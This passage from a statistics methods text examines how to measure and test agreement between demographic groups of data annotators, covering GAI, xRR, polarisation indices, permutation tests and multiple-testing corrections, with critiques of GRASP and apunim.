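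The group with a gender other than woman or man is smaller still, with 41 people. Its GAI is 2.17, and probably about six pairs of its members worked on the same batch, covering about 210 items. Cross-group pairs exist on every batch that at least one of the 41 people worked on, which is probably about 35 batches. The numerator and denominator of the GAI therefore come from largely different items, and a difference in how easy those items are to judge could move the GAI away from 1. Analysts should calculate both on the same items and report how many pairs of people contribute to each.

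### Skewed labels

Chance-corrected agreement also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and agree on 90 of them.

| | Both "toxic" | They differ | Both "not toxic" | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the labels are "toxic" | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| A tenth of the labels are "toxic" | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.45 |

The expected disagreement falls from 50% to 18%, so the same ten disagreements lower alpha more. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper about extracting descriptions of datasets, reports Gwet's AC1 beside alpha because alpha can underestimate agreement when labels are skewed. The two rows have AC1 values of 0.80 and 0.88.

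The better measure depends on the question. In the second row, the annotators flagged 15 comments between them but agreed on only five, so a low alpha is appropriate if the purpose is to find toxic comments. AC1 is better for measuring how often two people give the same answer.

A lenient group can have a lower alpha than a strict one even if members of both groups disagree equally often. In GRASP, "safe" labels outnumber "unsafe" ones by about two to one overall and by nearly three to one among white men. An analyst comparing these groups should report raw agreement and the share of each label as well as alpha.

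### Another trait that members share

A high GAI doesn't show which trait is responsible for the agreement. If P and Q in the first example are older women and R and S are younger men, the GAI is 3 whether annotators are grouped by age or by gender. Shuffling complete demographic profiles among annotators doesn't solve this, because each profile keeps age and gender together.

Based on the published cell counts for DICES-350, 55% of pairs of white annotators are in the same age band, compared with 32% of pairs with one white and one non-white annotator. If agreement were 0.05 higher within an age band than across bands, white annotators' IRR would exceed their xRR by about 0.011 even if race made no difference, which would give a GAI of about 1.07.

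In this dataset, however, age is unlikely to matter much. The IRR within age bands is between 0.166 and 0.189, close to the xRR of 0.171 to 0.179 between each band and the rest. White annotators' GAI is below 1, so they show no excess agreement that age could explain. Where a group does show excess agreement, the analyst can compare same-race pairs of annotators with different-race pairs within each age band. This requires enough annotators in every combination of race and age band, and it can't account for unrecorded traits.

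### A uniform shift in strictness

Suppose everyone in group 2 rates every comment one point higher than everyone in group 1, and a rating of 3 or more counts as toxic.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each member of group 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rating from each member of group 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Toxic according to group 1 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
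| Toxic according to group 2 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Both groups order the comments identically, and their ratings have a correlation of 1. Each group's IRR is also 1, but xRR is only 0.57 for the ratings and 0.40 for the yes/no labels, so the GAI is 1.75 for the ratings and 2.5 for the labels. In the first example, the women and men flagged equally many comments but disagreed about which ones, and xRR was 0.33. Very different disagreements can therefore produce similar xRR values.

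For yes/no labels, or for ratings with squared differences, rearranging the definition shows where the shift enters:

$$\kappa_x = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{XY}}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + \Delta^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_{XY}$ is the covariance across items between the two groups' labels, $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are the variances of single labels in each group, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' averages. A correlation doesn't depend on $\Delta$, but xRR and its normalised form do. Normalised xRR can therefore be reliably read as a correlation between the groups' views only when the groups use the labels at similar rates.

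The formula also helps to judge how much a shift matters. White men in DICES-350 called about 25% of conversations unsafe, compared with about 34% for everyone else. This makes $\Delta^2$ about 0.008 in a denominator of about 0.42, which lowers xRR by 2%, too little to explain the group's normalised value of 0.89.

In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators checked whether texts were relevant to particular social groups. They agreed on nearly the same share of texts about age (90.6%) and body weight (89.6%), but Cohen's kappa was 0.812 for age and 0.690 for weight. The paper attributes the lower kappa to a difference in how often the two annotators applied the label, not to disagreement about clear cases.

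With ratings, subtracting each group's average before calculating xRR removes a uniform shift. In the table, this would raise xRR from 0.57 to 1. An item response model is more suitable for yes/no labels, because the higher threshold has already erased the difference between some comments, and subtracting averages can't restore it.

Mishra and colleagues developed an order-based measure of whether items that an annotator scores higher are also more likely to be unsafe according to a reference. In a simulation with 30 annotators and 1,000 items, moving a proportion of the higher scores downwards hardly changed this measure but clearly lowered Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. A perfectly uniform shift would have left tau unchanged. The measure is suited to testing whether groups use a scale differently, but it requires a reference, such as experts' labels or other annotators' ratings.

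### Plurality agreement and cross-negentropy

Prabhakaran and colleagues include other measures of agreement between groups, which can conflict with xRR and with one another. Plurality agreement takes each group's most common label for each item and calculates alpha between the two lists. It is useful when a majority vote decides the final label. But if 51% of one group and 49% of another call a comment toxic, the groups are counted as disagreeing completely on that comment, while 51% and 99% count as perfect agreement.

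Plurality agreement also depends heavily on group size. In DICES-350, it is 0.80 between women and men but only 0.44 between the four multiracial women and everyone else, partly because the most popular answer among four people is a matter of chance. In D3, the pattern is reversed, with values of about 0.70 for women and men, between 0.76 and 0.80 for the eight regions, and 0.98 for the 41 annotators of another gender. The smallest groups labelled only a fraction of the items, so these high values may come from how missing labels were treated. Comparing raw values between groups of different sizes would be a mistake in either dataset.

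Cross-negentropy compares two groups' full distributions of answers to each item. It subtracts their cross-entropy from the maximum possible entropy, so a higher value is supposed to mean more agreement. With answer shares $p_k$ in one group and $q_k$ in the other, the cross-entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, which is low when the first group mostly chooses answers popular in the second.

This rewards a group for giving the common answer all the time. Suppose 20% of outsiders call each conversation unsafe. A group that also says "unsafe" 20% of the time has a cross-negentropy of 0.19. A group that says "unsafe" only 2% of the time has one of 0.44, although its answers are less like the outsiders'. (This calculation weights by the group's own answers. Weighting by the outsiders' answers would reverse the ranking.)

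The two measures conflict for White men in DICES-350. Their cross-negentropy is 0.505, the highest of any group, but their plurality agreement is 0.446, the second lowest of the ten combinations of race and gender. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to White men's preference for "safe". White men agree with the majority on the many conversations that most people find safe, but their majority vote often differs on the contested ones. The low plurality agreement is more relevant to the question of which replies a group finds unsafe.

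The two matching measures of agreement within a group, plurality size and negentropy, have a similar weakness. Plurality size is the average share of a group that chooses its most popular label. When only one member labels a comment, that share is always 100%. If a group makes up 15% of annotators and each comment has five labels, about 70% of the comments labeled by anyone in the group have only one label from it.

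### Measuring polarisation instead

*Are we chasing ghosts?* avoids agreement measures because they can hide minority views. It instead uses the normalised distance from unimodality, which measures whether an item's ratings form more than one peak. Suppose 40%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 30% of annotators choose ratings 1 to 5 respectively. The largest rise moving away from the main peak at 1 is 20 points, from 4 to 5. Dividing this by the height of the main peak gives 0.5. With only two possible labels, there can be no rise away from the main peak, so the measure can't reveal a split.

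Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare polarisation within a demographic group with the average polarisation in random groups of the same size. They do this comment by comment, because pooling ratings across comments can hide a division between groups. If women find one comment toxic and men another, each gender's pooled ratings have two peaks, even though members of each gender agree with one another about each comment. They conclude that about 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate.

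According to the paper's text, a positive value of the resulting index, called apunim, means that a group disagrees with the others, but according to the formula it means that the group is more divided internally than random groups. In DICES-350, the index is 0.066 for Asian annotators and −0.043 for Black annotators. This fits the reading based on the formula, because Asian annotators have a low IRR in GRASP and Black annotators a relatively high one, though the two papers analyse slightly different labels and panels. If that reading is correct, the index of 0.53 for transgender annotators in CTDP, based on only 31 labels, would mean that they were divided among themselves.

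### Asking annotators to predict other groups' labels

Comparing a group's predictions of other people's labels with the labels those people gave can show how well the group understands them. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used xRR to make this comparison. Their annotators judged whether comments on American news videos were offensive, then predicted how supporters of other political camps would judge the same comments.

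| Who predicts whose labels | xRR with the actual labels | Normalised xRR |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans predict Democrats | 0.140 | 0.82 |
| Independents predict Democrats | 0.183 | 0.93 |
| Democrats predict Republicans | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| Independents predict Republicans | 0.163 | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the published IRRs. Independents' predictions were closer to both parties' labels, and the normalised values suggest that lower noise was not the only reason. Pandita and colleagues infer that Independents could sometimes stand in for other groups when money is short, but warn that outsiders may miss coded insults.

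They also applied the GAI to 5,000 comments from CTDP, before and after removing 17 annotators, 12 of them Republicans, whom a quality score had marked as unreliable. Removing them raised Republicans' IRR from 0.185 to 0.307 and their xRR from 0.237 to 0.275, so their GAI rose from 0.78 to 1.12. The quality score rewards agreement with other annotators, so some increase in both IRR and xRR was inevitable. But the 250 batches in the sample had places for 1,250 annotators, and removing fewer than 2% of them was enough to make Republicans look like a cohesive group instead of an unusually divided one.

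## Testing a group against randomly drawn groups

Since so few annotators can move a GAI from below 1 to above it, an analyst needs to know how far it can stray from 1 by chance. No simple formula gives its standard error, because each person belongs to many pairs and each item has labels from many people. A permutation test gets around this by drawing random groups from the same panel and checking whether the real group stands out among them. In GRASP, Prabhakaran and colleagues test every measure of agreement this way. The steps are:

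1. Arrange the labels with one row per annotator and calculate the statistic, such as IRR, for the real group.
2. Shuffle the demographic profiles, so that each row receives some annotator's complete profile at random. The labels stay where they are.
3. Recalculate the statistic for the people who now count as members of the group.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Find where the real value lies among the shuffled ones.

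If $b$ of $N$ shuffles give a value at least as high as the real one, the p-value for an unusually high result is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001.

In the earlier example with annotators P, Q, R and S, the two women agreed perfectly in the first version, so their IRR was 1.00. There are six ways to choose two people from four. Two of these pairs (P with Q, and R with S) give an IRR of 1.00, and the other four give 0.39. The p-value is 2/6, or 0.33, so even perfect agreement between the women is no evidence about gender here.

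The test allows for group size automatically. In DICES-350, the four multiracial women have the lowest IRR of any group, 0.041, but it isn't significant because random groups of four often have an IRR that low. The nine Asian women's IRR of 0.073 is significant before correction for multiple tests. In D3, the GAI of annotators aged 18 to 30 is only 1.068, but there are about 2,000 of them, and the result remains significant after correction.

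### Keeping one person's labels together

Shuffling the labels within each comment preserves how many people flagged it but breaks the link between labels from the same person. Suppose six annotators label 20 comments, and three flag every comment and three flag none. The table shows the first four comments before and after one such shuffle.

| Annotator | Gender | Real labels | After shuffling within comments |
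|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | woman | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | woman | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | man | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 5 | man | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 | man | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The women flag 67% of the comments and the men 33%. Three strict people can't be split equally between two groups of three, so every shuffle of the profiles produces a gap of at least 33 points, and the two-sided p-value is 1.

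Shuffling labels within each comment makes all six annotators look moderate, each flagging about half of the comments. Over 20 comments, the gap between random groups then has a standard deviation of only ten points. The real gap is 3.3 standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is about 0.0015. With 200 comments, the p-value would be close to zero, even though the study would still have only six annotators. The test counts labels instead of people, which is the mistake many analysts use it to avoid.

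### What the test assumes

The null hypothesis is that annotators' profiles are unrelated to their labels, so every assignment of profiles to annotators was equally likely. Rejecting it doesn't show how profiles and labels are related, since high inter-rater reliability (IRR) can come from consistent labelling instead of a shared view.

Comparing averages raises a similar problem. Suppose a panel has nine white men and 95 other people, drawn from populations that are equally strict on average, but the white men's individual averages have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large. Random groups of nine consist mostly of the less variable people, so their averages differ less from one another than the averages of real samples of nine white men would. Using normal approximations, a permutation test of the gap would give a significant result about 16% of the time instead of 5%. Dividing the gap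 by its standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle, largely fixes this.

Random groups mix people from different demographics. Most random groups of 12 will include at least one white man, so if white men label differently, those groups will agree a little less. Latine women could then seem unusually cohesive even if they labelled exactly like everyone else except white men.

For the same reason, a significant result for Latine women doesn't show that the combination of race and gender matters. In DICES-350, Latine annotators as a whole have a significantly high IRR (0.215), so the women's 0.238 might reflect race alone. To test gender, the analyst should shuffle gender labels only among the 22 Latine annotators. The 12 "woman" labels can be assigned in 646,646 ways, which is enough for a test.

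Finally, every shuffle uses the same items, so a significant result applies only to those items.

### Shuffling within batches and countries

Demographic profiles are interchangeable only among annotators who could have been given each other's comments. Suppose ten annotators label mild comments and ten others label severe ones. Regardless of gender, each annotator in the first group flags 20% of the comments and each in the second flags 80%.

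| | Women | Men | Share flagged by each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild batch | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Severe batch | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Average share flagged | 32% | 68% | |

If the analyst shuffles gender among all 20 people, most shuffles put about five women in each batch. A gap of 36 points or more, in either direction, appears in only 2.3% of shuffles, so the analyst finds a significant gender difference that doesn't exist. If the analyst shuffles only within batches, the mild batch always has eight women, so the gap is always 36 points and the p-value is 1.

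If a study recruited people in India and the United States, shuffling ethnicity within each country likewise avoids attributing differences between the countries to ethnicity. If all the South Asian annotators lived in India and all the white annotators in the United States, shuffling within countries would change nothing, and the analyst could not separate the effect of ethnicity from that of country. To allow for a confounder such as age, the analyst can similarly shuffle race within age bands.

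Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a procedure that shuffles all annotators at once. This is reasonable for DICES-350, where all annotators lived in the United States and labelled all 350 conversations. It is less suitable for D3, which has annotators from eight regions and items in batches of 35. The low xRR of people over 50 in the Sinosphere (0.061) is significant after correction, but so is the whole region's (0.087). To find out whether age matters there, the analyst would have to shuffle ages among the region's 540 annotators, preferably within batches.

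D3's design also spreads each region's members over the batches more evenly than a random draw would, because each item has labels from at least three people per region. If the 551 North Americans are spread evenly over about 130 batches, roughly 900 pairs of them share a batch, compared with about 1,130 pairs in a random group of the same size. The extra pairs make the random groups' IRRs less noisy than the real group's, so regional differences will come out as significant slightly too often.

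### The missing doubling in GRASP

A group can agree unusually well or unusually badly, so the test has to allow for both. In the published formula, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher value than the real one if the real value is above the middle of the shuffled values, and the share with a lower value if it is below. The formula doesn't double this share, and Prabhakaran and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 for both directions.

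When profiles don't matter, the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled values. It falls in the top 5% one time in twenty and in the bottom 5% just as often, so the formula gives a p-value below 0.05 about 10% of the time. Someone who predicted high agreement in advance could use the upper tail alone, but choosing the tail after seeing the result requires doubling the p-value. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by using the middle 99% of their shuffled correlations, which allows for both tails.

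This criticism comes from analyzing the formula, and Prabhakaran and colleagues don't discuss it. Their paper doesn't link to its code, so readers can't check whether the program behind the published tables doubled the p-values. If it didn't, every result for which the formula gives a p-value between 0.025 and 0.05 should lose its single asterisk. The tables show asterisks instead of p-values, so they don't reveal which results these are. The correction for multiple tests starts from the same p-values, so it doesn't remove the error.

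Prabhakaran and colleagues note that they found many more significant results than chance would predict. Of the 60 IRR, xRR and GAI values for the 20 groups in DICES-350, 17 are significant before correction. Chance would produce about three at a true 5% level and about six at 10%, so their observation holds at either level. However, the 17 results are weaker evidence than 17 separate findings would be, because the groups overlap and GAI is calculated from the other two measures. Asian women, Latine women and white women account for nine of the 17.

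A smaller flaw is that the formula counts only shuffles that go beyond the real value and leaves out those that tie with it. In the example with P, Q, R and S, no shuffle exceeds 1.00, so the formula gives a p-value of 0 instead of 0.33. Ties are rare with hundreds of items, but they can matter when groups are small and items are few.

### Polarisation beyond chance

Apunim, the index of Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, also compares real groups with random ones, but by their polarisation instead of their agreement. It is based on the normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU), the largest rise away from the main peak divided by that peak's height. If $f_k$ is the share of ratings at step $k$ of the scale and $m$ the most common rating, then

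$$\mathrm{nDFU} = \frac{1}{f_m}\max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{k>m}(f_k-f_{k-1}),\ \max_{k<m}(f_k-f_{k+1})\Bigr)$$

With only two ratings, nDFU is 1 if they are at least two points apart and 0 otherwise. Most comments in CTDP have five labels, so a group's nDFU on a single comment often depends on whether two people happened to differ by at least two points.

A comment can also divide people in a way that has nothing to do with any group. Perhaps half of the annotators take it as a joke and half as a threat, whatever their background. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos call this inherent polarisation. To separate it from group differences, they keep only comments with an nDFU of at least 0.2 and average the group's own nDFU over them. They then do the same for random groups of the same size. If $P_{\text{group}}$ and $P_{\text{random}}$ are the two averages, the score is

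$$\text{apunim} = \frac{P_{\text{group}} - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose ten women and ten men rate a comment, giving ten ratings of 1 and ten of 5. The nDFU of all 20 ratings is 1, regardless of which gender gave which ratings. Groups of ten drawn at random from these 20 people have an average nDFU of 0.73.

| Women's ratings | nDFU among the women | Apunim |
|---|---|---|
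| ten 1s | 0 | −2.76 |
| four 1s and six 5s | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| five 1s and five 5s | 1 | 1.00 |

The score is strongly negative in the first row, where gender explains the whole disagreement, but reaches its maximum in the last row, where gender explains nothing. This happens because an exactly even split is more polarised than the average random group's split. About a third of random groups also split exactly evenly, so a score from one comment means little.

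This fits the reading based on the formula, in which a positive score means internal division. Apunim's *Module Documentation*, which describes the accompanying software library, follows the paper's text instead, but the worked example in Apunim's *Usage Examples* also supports the reading based on the formula. In the example, three members of group A give two comments low ratings, and three members of group B give the same comments high ratings. Group A scores −1.35 and group B scores −1.78, both outside the paper's stated range of −1 to 1. The formula has no fixed lower limit, and a group without internal polarisation scores below −1 whenever random groups average above 0.5.

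In CTDP, the score rises steadily from −0.080 for annotators who don't consider religion important to 0.049 for those who consider it very important. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that very religious annotators agree among themselves and disagree with others. But under the formula, a score of 0.049 means that these annotators are more divided among themselves than random groups are.

In the second study by Sap and colleagues, Black annotators score −0.297 and white annotators 0.140. Recruitment may explain part of this difference, because the study's quotas guaranteed a political mix among the white annotators of each post but not among the Black annotators.

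The figures for the two DICES datasets are less reliable. One table gives Latine annotators in DICES-990 a score of −0.133 and another gives −0.003. The second score and its label count are identical to those for DICES-350, so it is probably a copying error. Scores for small groups in CTDP also need caution. The score of 0.53 mentioned earlier for transgender annotators is 0.001 in another version of the paper, which bases it on 2,306 labels.

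### A t-test against 100 random partitions

To test whether a score is significant, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos randomly divide the labels into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, repeat this 100 times and calculate apunim for each partition. They then run a t-test comparing the real score with the random scores. The test statistic is the difference between the real score and the mean of the random scores, divided by the standard error of that mean. With 100 partitions, the standard error is a tenth of the random scores' standard deviation.

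| Distance from the random average | t | p-value from the t-test | Random partitions at least as far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1 | 0.32 | 92% |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 2 | 0.048 | 84% |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 3 | 0.003 | 76% |
| 2 standard deviations | 20 | almost 0 | 5% |

A score 0.3 standard deviations above the average thus looks highly significant, although 38% of the random partitions exceed it and another 38% lie equally far below. The t-test shows that the average of the random scores differs from the real one, which is true of nearly every random score as well. It doesn't show that the real score is unusual. If a group's members were themselves picked at random, the test would find a significant result about 84% of the time. Using more partitions would make this worse, because the standard error would shrink further. (The table and the 84% are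 calculations that assume normally distributed scores.)

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first tested whether apunim was zero, found that it rarely was, and suspected that inherent polarisation was the reason. They then changed the null value from zero to the average score of random partitions, which they describe as a much stricter test. But the apunim formula already subtracts the random groups' average polarisation. Because the software uses the same partitions for both steps, the random scores average exactly zero, so the new null hypothesis is the same as the old one.

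The software may not carry out the test exactly as the paper describes. Only about half of the 60 scores published for CTDP are significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the described test should produce even if no characteristic mattered. The p-values for the two groups in Apunim's worked example are 0.11 and 0.13, whereas the paper's t-test should give a t-statistic with an absolute value of about 24 and a p-value near zero. The library's download page, *Apunim*, offers a newer release (1.0.6) than the paper used, so the calculation may also have changed. Anyone who relies on these p-values should first run the library on shuffled profiles and check that about 5% of the results are significant.

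### Random groups that change from comment to comment

A random "group" can also consist of different people on every comment, a problem that more careful counting would not solve. The paper's algorithm partitions each comment's labels separately. The function in Apunim cannot keep one person's labels together, because it accepts labels, group names and comment numbers but no annotator numbers.

Real groups keep the same members from one conversation to the next. If one of the Asian annotators in DICES-350 always chooses the opposite end of the scale from the others, that person raises the group's polarisation on many conversations. In the random partitions, the same person is in the group for only some conversations, so the effect largely averages out. The random groups' scores therefore vary too little, which can make an ordinary group seem unusual.

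CTDP has a milder version of this problem because the same five people usually labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Suppose a group's polarisation on any two comments from a batch has a correlation of 0.1, and the analysis includes the whole batch. Drawing partitions separately for each comment would make the standard deviation of the random scores too small by a factor of about 1.7. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos acknowledge that their random scores may depend on one another through the sample. They also correctly note that a non-parametric test on the same partitions would not remove this dependence, so the partitions themselves have to change.

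### Twenty annotators per item

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos arrived at their figure of about 20 annotators per comment by drawing annotators at random with replacement, starting with three per comment, and measuring how much the observed polarisation varied over 30 draws. The variation fell quickly at first and only slowly after about 20 annotators.

Such a curve would flatten even if more annotators remained useful. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from five to 20 annotators halves it, and halving it again takes 80 annotators. Whether 20 is enough depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. CTDP and the posts of Sap and colleagues typically have only five or six labels per item, so the evidence on groups of around 20 annotators has to come from the two DICES datasets, where most conversations are not polarised.

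The number of annotators from each group also matters, because Apunim uses the polarisation within a group. With 20 randomly chosen annotators per comment, a group that makes up 13% of the panel provides only 2.6 labels on average. Getting 20 labels from that group would take about 154 annotators per comment, or a quota.

### A valid test at a reasonable cost

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried a permutation test but abandoned it because it required too much computation. Their analysis of 20,000 CTDP comments took about 12 hours with 100 partitions, while the other datasets took no more than a minute each. They attribute the delay to the program's repeated memory allocation and plan to fix it.

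The t-test saves almost no computation compared with counting how many of the 100 random scores lie beyond the real one. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the standard error would also add no computation, and it would give a score 0.3 standard deviations from the average a p-value of 0.76. Drawing enough partitions does take computation. With 100, the smallest p-value after doubling is about 0.02, which is too coarse for comparing many groups.

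A valid test would shuffle complete profiles among annotators within each batch and recalculate the group's average nDFU over the same comments. This keeps each person's labels together and leaves the number of group members on each comment unchanged. The random baseline in the apunim formula doesn't affect the ranking of the shuffles, so the analyst can compare $P_{\text{group}}$ directly. If $b_{\text{high}}$ and $b_{\text{low}}$ are the numbers of shuffles with values at least as high and at least as low as the real one, then

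$$p = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2\,(1+\min(b_{\text{high}},\,b_{\text{low}}))}{N+1}\right)$$

Shuffling can be fast for CTDP because five annotators can form only 32 subsets, including the empty one. A program can calculate the nDFU of every subset once for each comment, which gives 640,000 values for 20,000 comments. Each shuffle then only looks up the right values and averages them, so 10,000 shuffles are practical. DICES-350 has far too many subsets to list, but if 100 partitions take a minute, 10,000 should take less than two hours.

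Annotators in CTDP gave an average of about 31 labels each, so many worked on more than one batch. Shuffling gender labels separately within each batch could make the same person a woman in one batch and a man in another. Selecting batches with no annotators in common avoids this. Sampling whole batches is also better than sampling single comments, because the number of different people matters more than the number of comments.

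In the library's own example, if the same six people rated both comments, there are 20 ways to choose three of them as group A. Only two of these choices, the real group A and the other three people, have no polarisation on either comment, so the p-value for unusually low polarisation is 2/20, or 0.10, and doubling it gives 0.20. The two groups give completely different ratings, but six people are too few to show that group membership explains the difference.

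## Correcting for the number of groups and outcomes examined

Even a valid permutation test gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is nothing to find, and researchers rarely run only one test. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With 60 tests, it is 95%.

The number of tests grows quickly because an analyst's choices multiply. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared 20 groups in DICES-350 (three age bands, two genders, five racial groups and ten combinations of race and gender) on seven measures of agreement, for a total of 140 tests. The annotators had judged each conversation on 16 aspects of safety, and testing each aspect separately would have required 2,240 tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead counted an annotator's overall judgment as "unsafe" if the annotator answered "unsafe"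 on at least one aspect. An analyst who kept the aspects separate, tried two ways of handling "unsure" and repeated every test on a subset of the conversations would run 8,960 tests. If demographics made no difference, about 448 would still be significant at the 0.05 level.

A correction may also need to count comparisons the analyst made only by eye. Suppose an analyst plots the averages of ten groups, notices that one stands out and tests only that one. The paper will contain a single p-value, but the chance of a false positive is about 40% if the groups are independent.

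### Three corrections applied to one list

The table shows made-up p-values from comparing each of eight groups with everyone else. Six of the p-values are below 0.05. The other columns give the threshold each p-value has to meet under three common corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
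| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.049 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and only the smallest p-value here meets that limit. Holm's procedure (1979) uses the same limit for the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by seven for the next, by six for the one after, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. Here it finds two significant differences. Both methods keep the chance of any false finding across the whole list at 5% or less. Holm's procedure is usually the better choice because it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni.

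The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank, counted from the smallest, and dividing by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its limit is significant, and so are all smaller ones. In the table, that p-value is 0.024, with a limit of 0.025, so the first four differences are significant. The third is included even though its p-value of 0.020 exceeds its own limit.

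This procedure controls the false discovery rate. If researchers used it in many studies, on average no more than 5% of the findings in a study would be false (counting a study without findings as zero). This average doesn't mean that each finding has a 5% chance of being false, and the weakest of the four findings is more doubtful than the strongest.

The Benjamini-Hochberg result also depends on which other tests the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds 12 comparisons with obvious answers, such as whether people find posts with slurs more toxic than weather reports, and all have p-values near zero. The p-value of 0.041 then ranks 17th of 20, its limit rises to 0.0425, and the fifth group becomes significant without any new evidence about it.

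A permutation test needs enough shuffles to reach these limits. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.002, so no result could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests. The correction requires a p-value of about 0.0008, which takes at least 2,399 shuffles.

### Which tests belong together

All three corrections require the analyst to decide which tests form one family. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) bases this decision on the claim being made. If a significant result for any one group would be enough to conclude that "demographics matter in DICES-350", every test that could have supported this conclusion belongs to the family. A researcher who makes a claim only about white men, based on one test of white men, needs no correction. Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, but each test's own chance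 of a false positive stays at 5%.

This is right for a test chosen in advance, but it is less reassuring when researchers choose a claim for the abstract because its p-value was small. Suppose a study runs 60 tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and six of the differences are real. If the study has 50% power to detect each real difference, it will find about three of them and 2.7 false ones, so almost half of its significant results will be false. If another researcher tests a single difference that has an even chance of being real, with the same power and false-positive rate, a significant result has only about a 9% chance of being false.

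The correction should cover every test the authors could have based their claim on. A reader who only ever cared about the five racial groups can reasonably correct for five tests, if the paper gives exact p-values.

### Overlapping groups

The 20 groups in DICES-350 are far from independent. Every annotator belongs to four of them, and the 12 Latine women make up more than half of the Latine group. Cross-replication reliability (xRR) between women and everyone else equals xRR between men and everyone else, so the 60 tests of IRR, xRR and GAI include one test twice.

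When overlapping tests tend to reach or miss significance together, false findings cluster. Their expected number stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls below the 95% calculated for independent tests. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid for any kind of overlap, though they may be stricter than necessary.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and many positively related ones, but comparing each group with everyone else can also make tests negatively related. If white annotators happen to be lenient, the other groups look stricter by comparison. A variant that is valid for any dependence between tests divides the limits by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ for $m$ tests. For the list of eight, this sum is 2.72, and none of the differences would be significant.

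Permutation tests work better because each shuffle preserves the overlap between tests. The analyst shuffles the demographic profiles many times, calculates the p-values of all 60 tests for each shuffle, and records the smallest. A result from the unshuffled data is significant if its p-value is lower than the smallest one in at least 95% of the shuffles. If several tests are nearly duplicates, the smallest p-value will rarely be extreme, so the threshold will be more lenient than Bonferroni's. This takes little extra computation because the shuffles already exist.

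### The case against strict correction

Strict correction makes real differences much harder to find. Under the normal approximation, a study with 80% power for a single test has only about 29% power after a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests, and restoring 80% power would take about 2.2 times as many annotators. In exploratory work, a missed difference may mean that nobody recruits more people from that group, while a false alarm may only lead to some unnecessary recruitment.

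Prabhakaran and colleagues note that some researchers would never use p-values in exploratory work or would insist on corrections such as Bonferroni, while others consider these approaches so restrictive that important discoveries may be lost. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report results both with and without a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They consider both worth attention but expect the corrected results to be more repeatable.

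Reporting significance both before and after correction is a sensible basis for deciding whom to study next, but uncorrected results may be treated as conclusions before anyone has followed them up. In the D3 data, the 41 annotators whose gender was neither woman nor man had a GAI of 2.17. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe this as significant after correction and say it shows the importance of prioritising non-binary annotators. But both tables that include this result mark it with a single asterisk, which means it was significant only before correction.

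Another approach estimates how many differences are real without identifying which ones. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) describes tests of whether at least $u$ of $n$ differences are real. One version drops the $u-1$ smallest p-values and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the rest. If any of these is significant, the analyst concludes that at least $u$ differences are real. For the list of eight, the test is significant for $u = 1$ and $u = 2$ but not for $u = 3$, so the analyst can be 95% confident that at least two are real.

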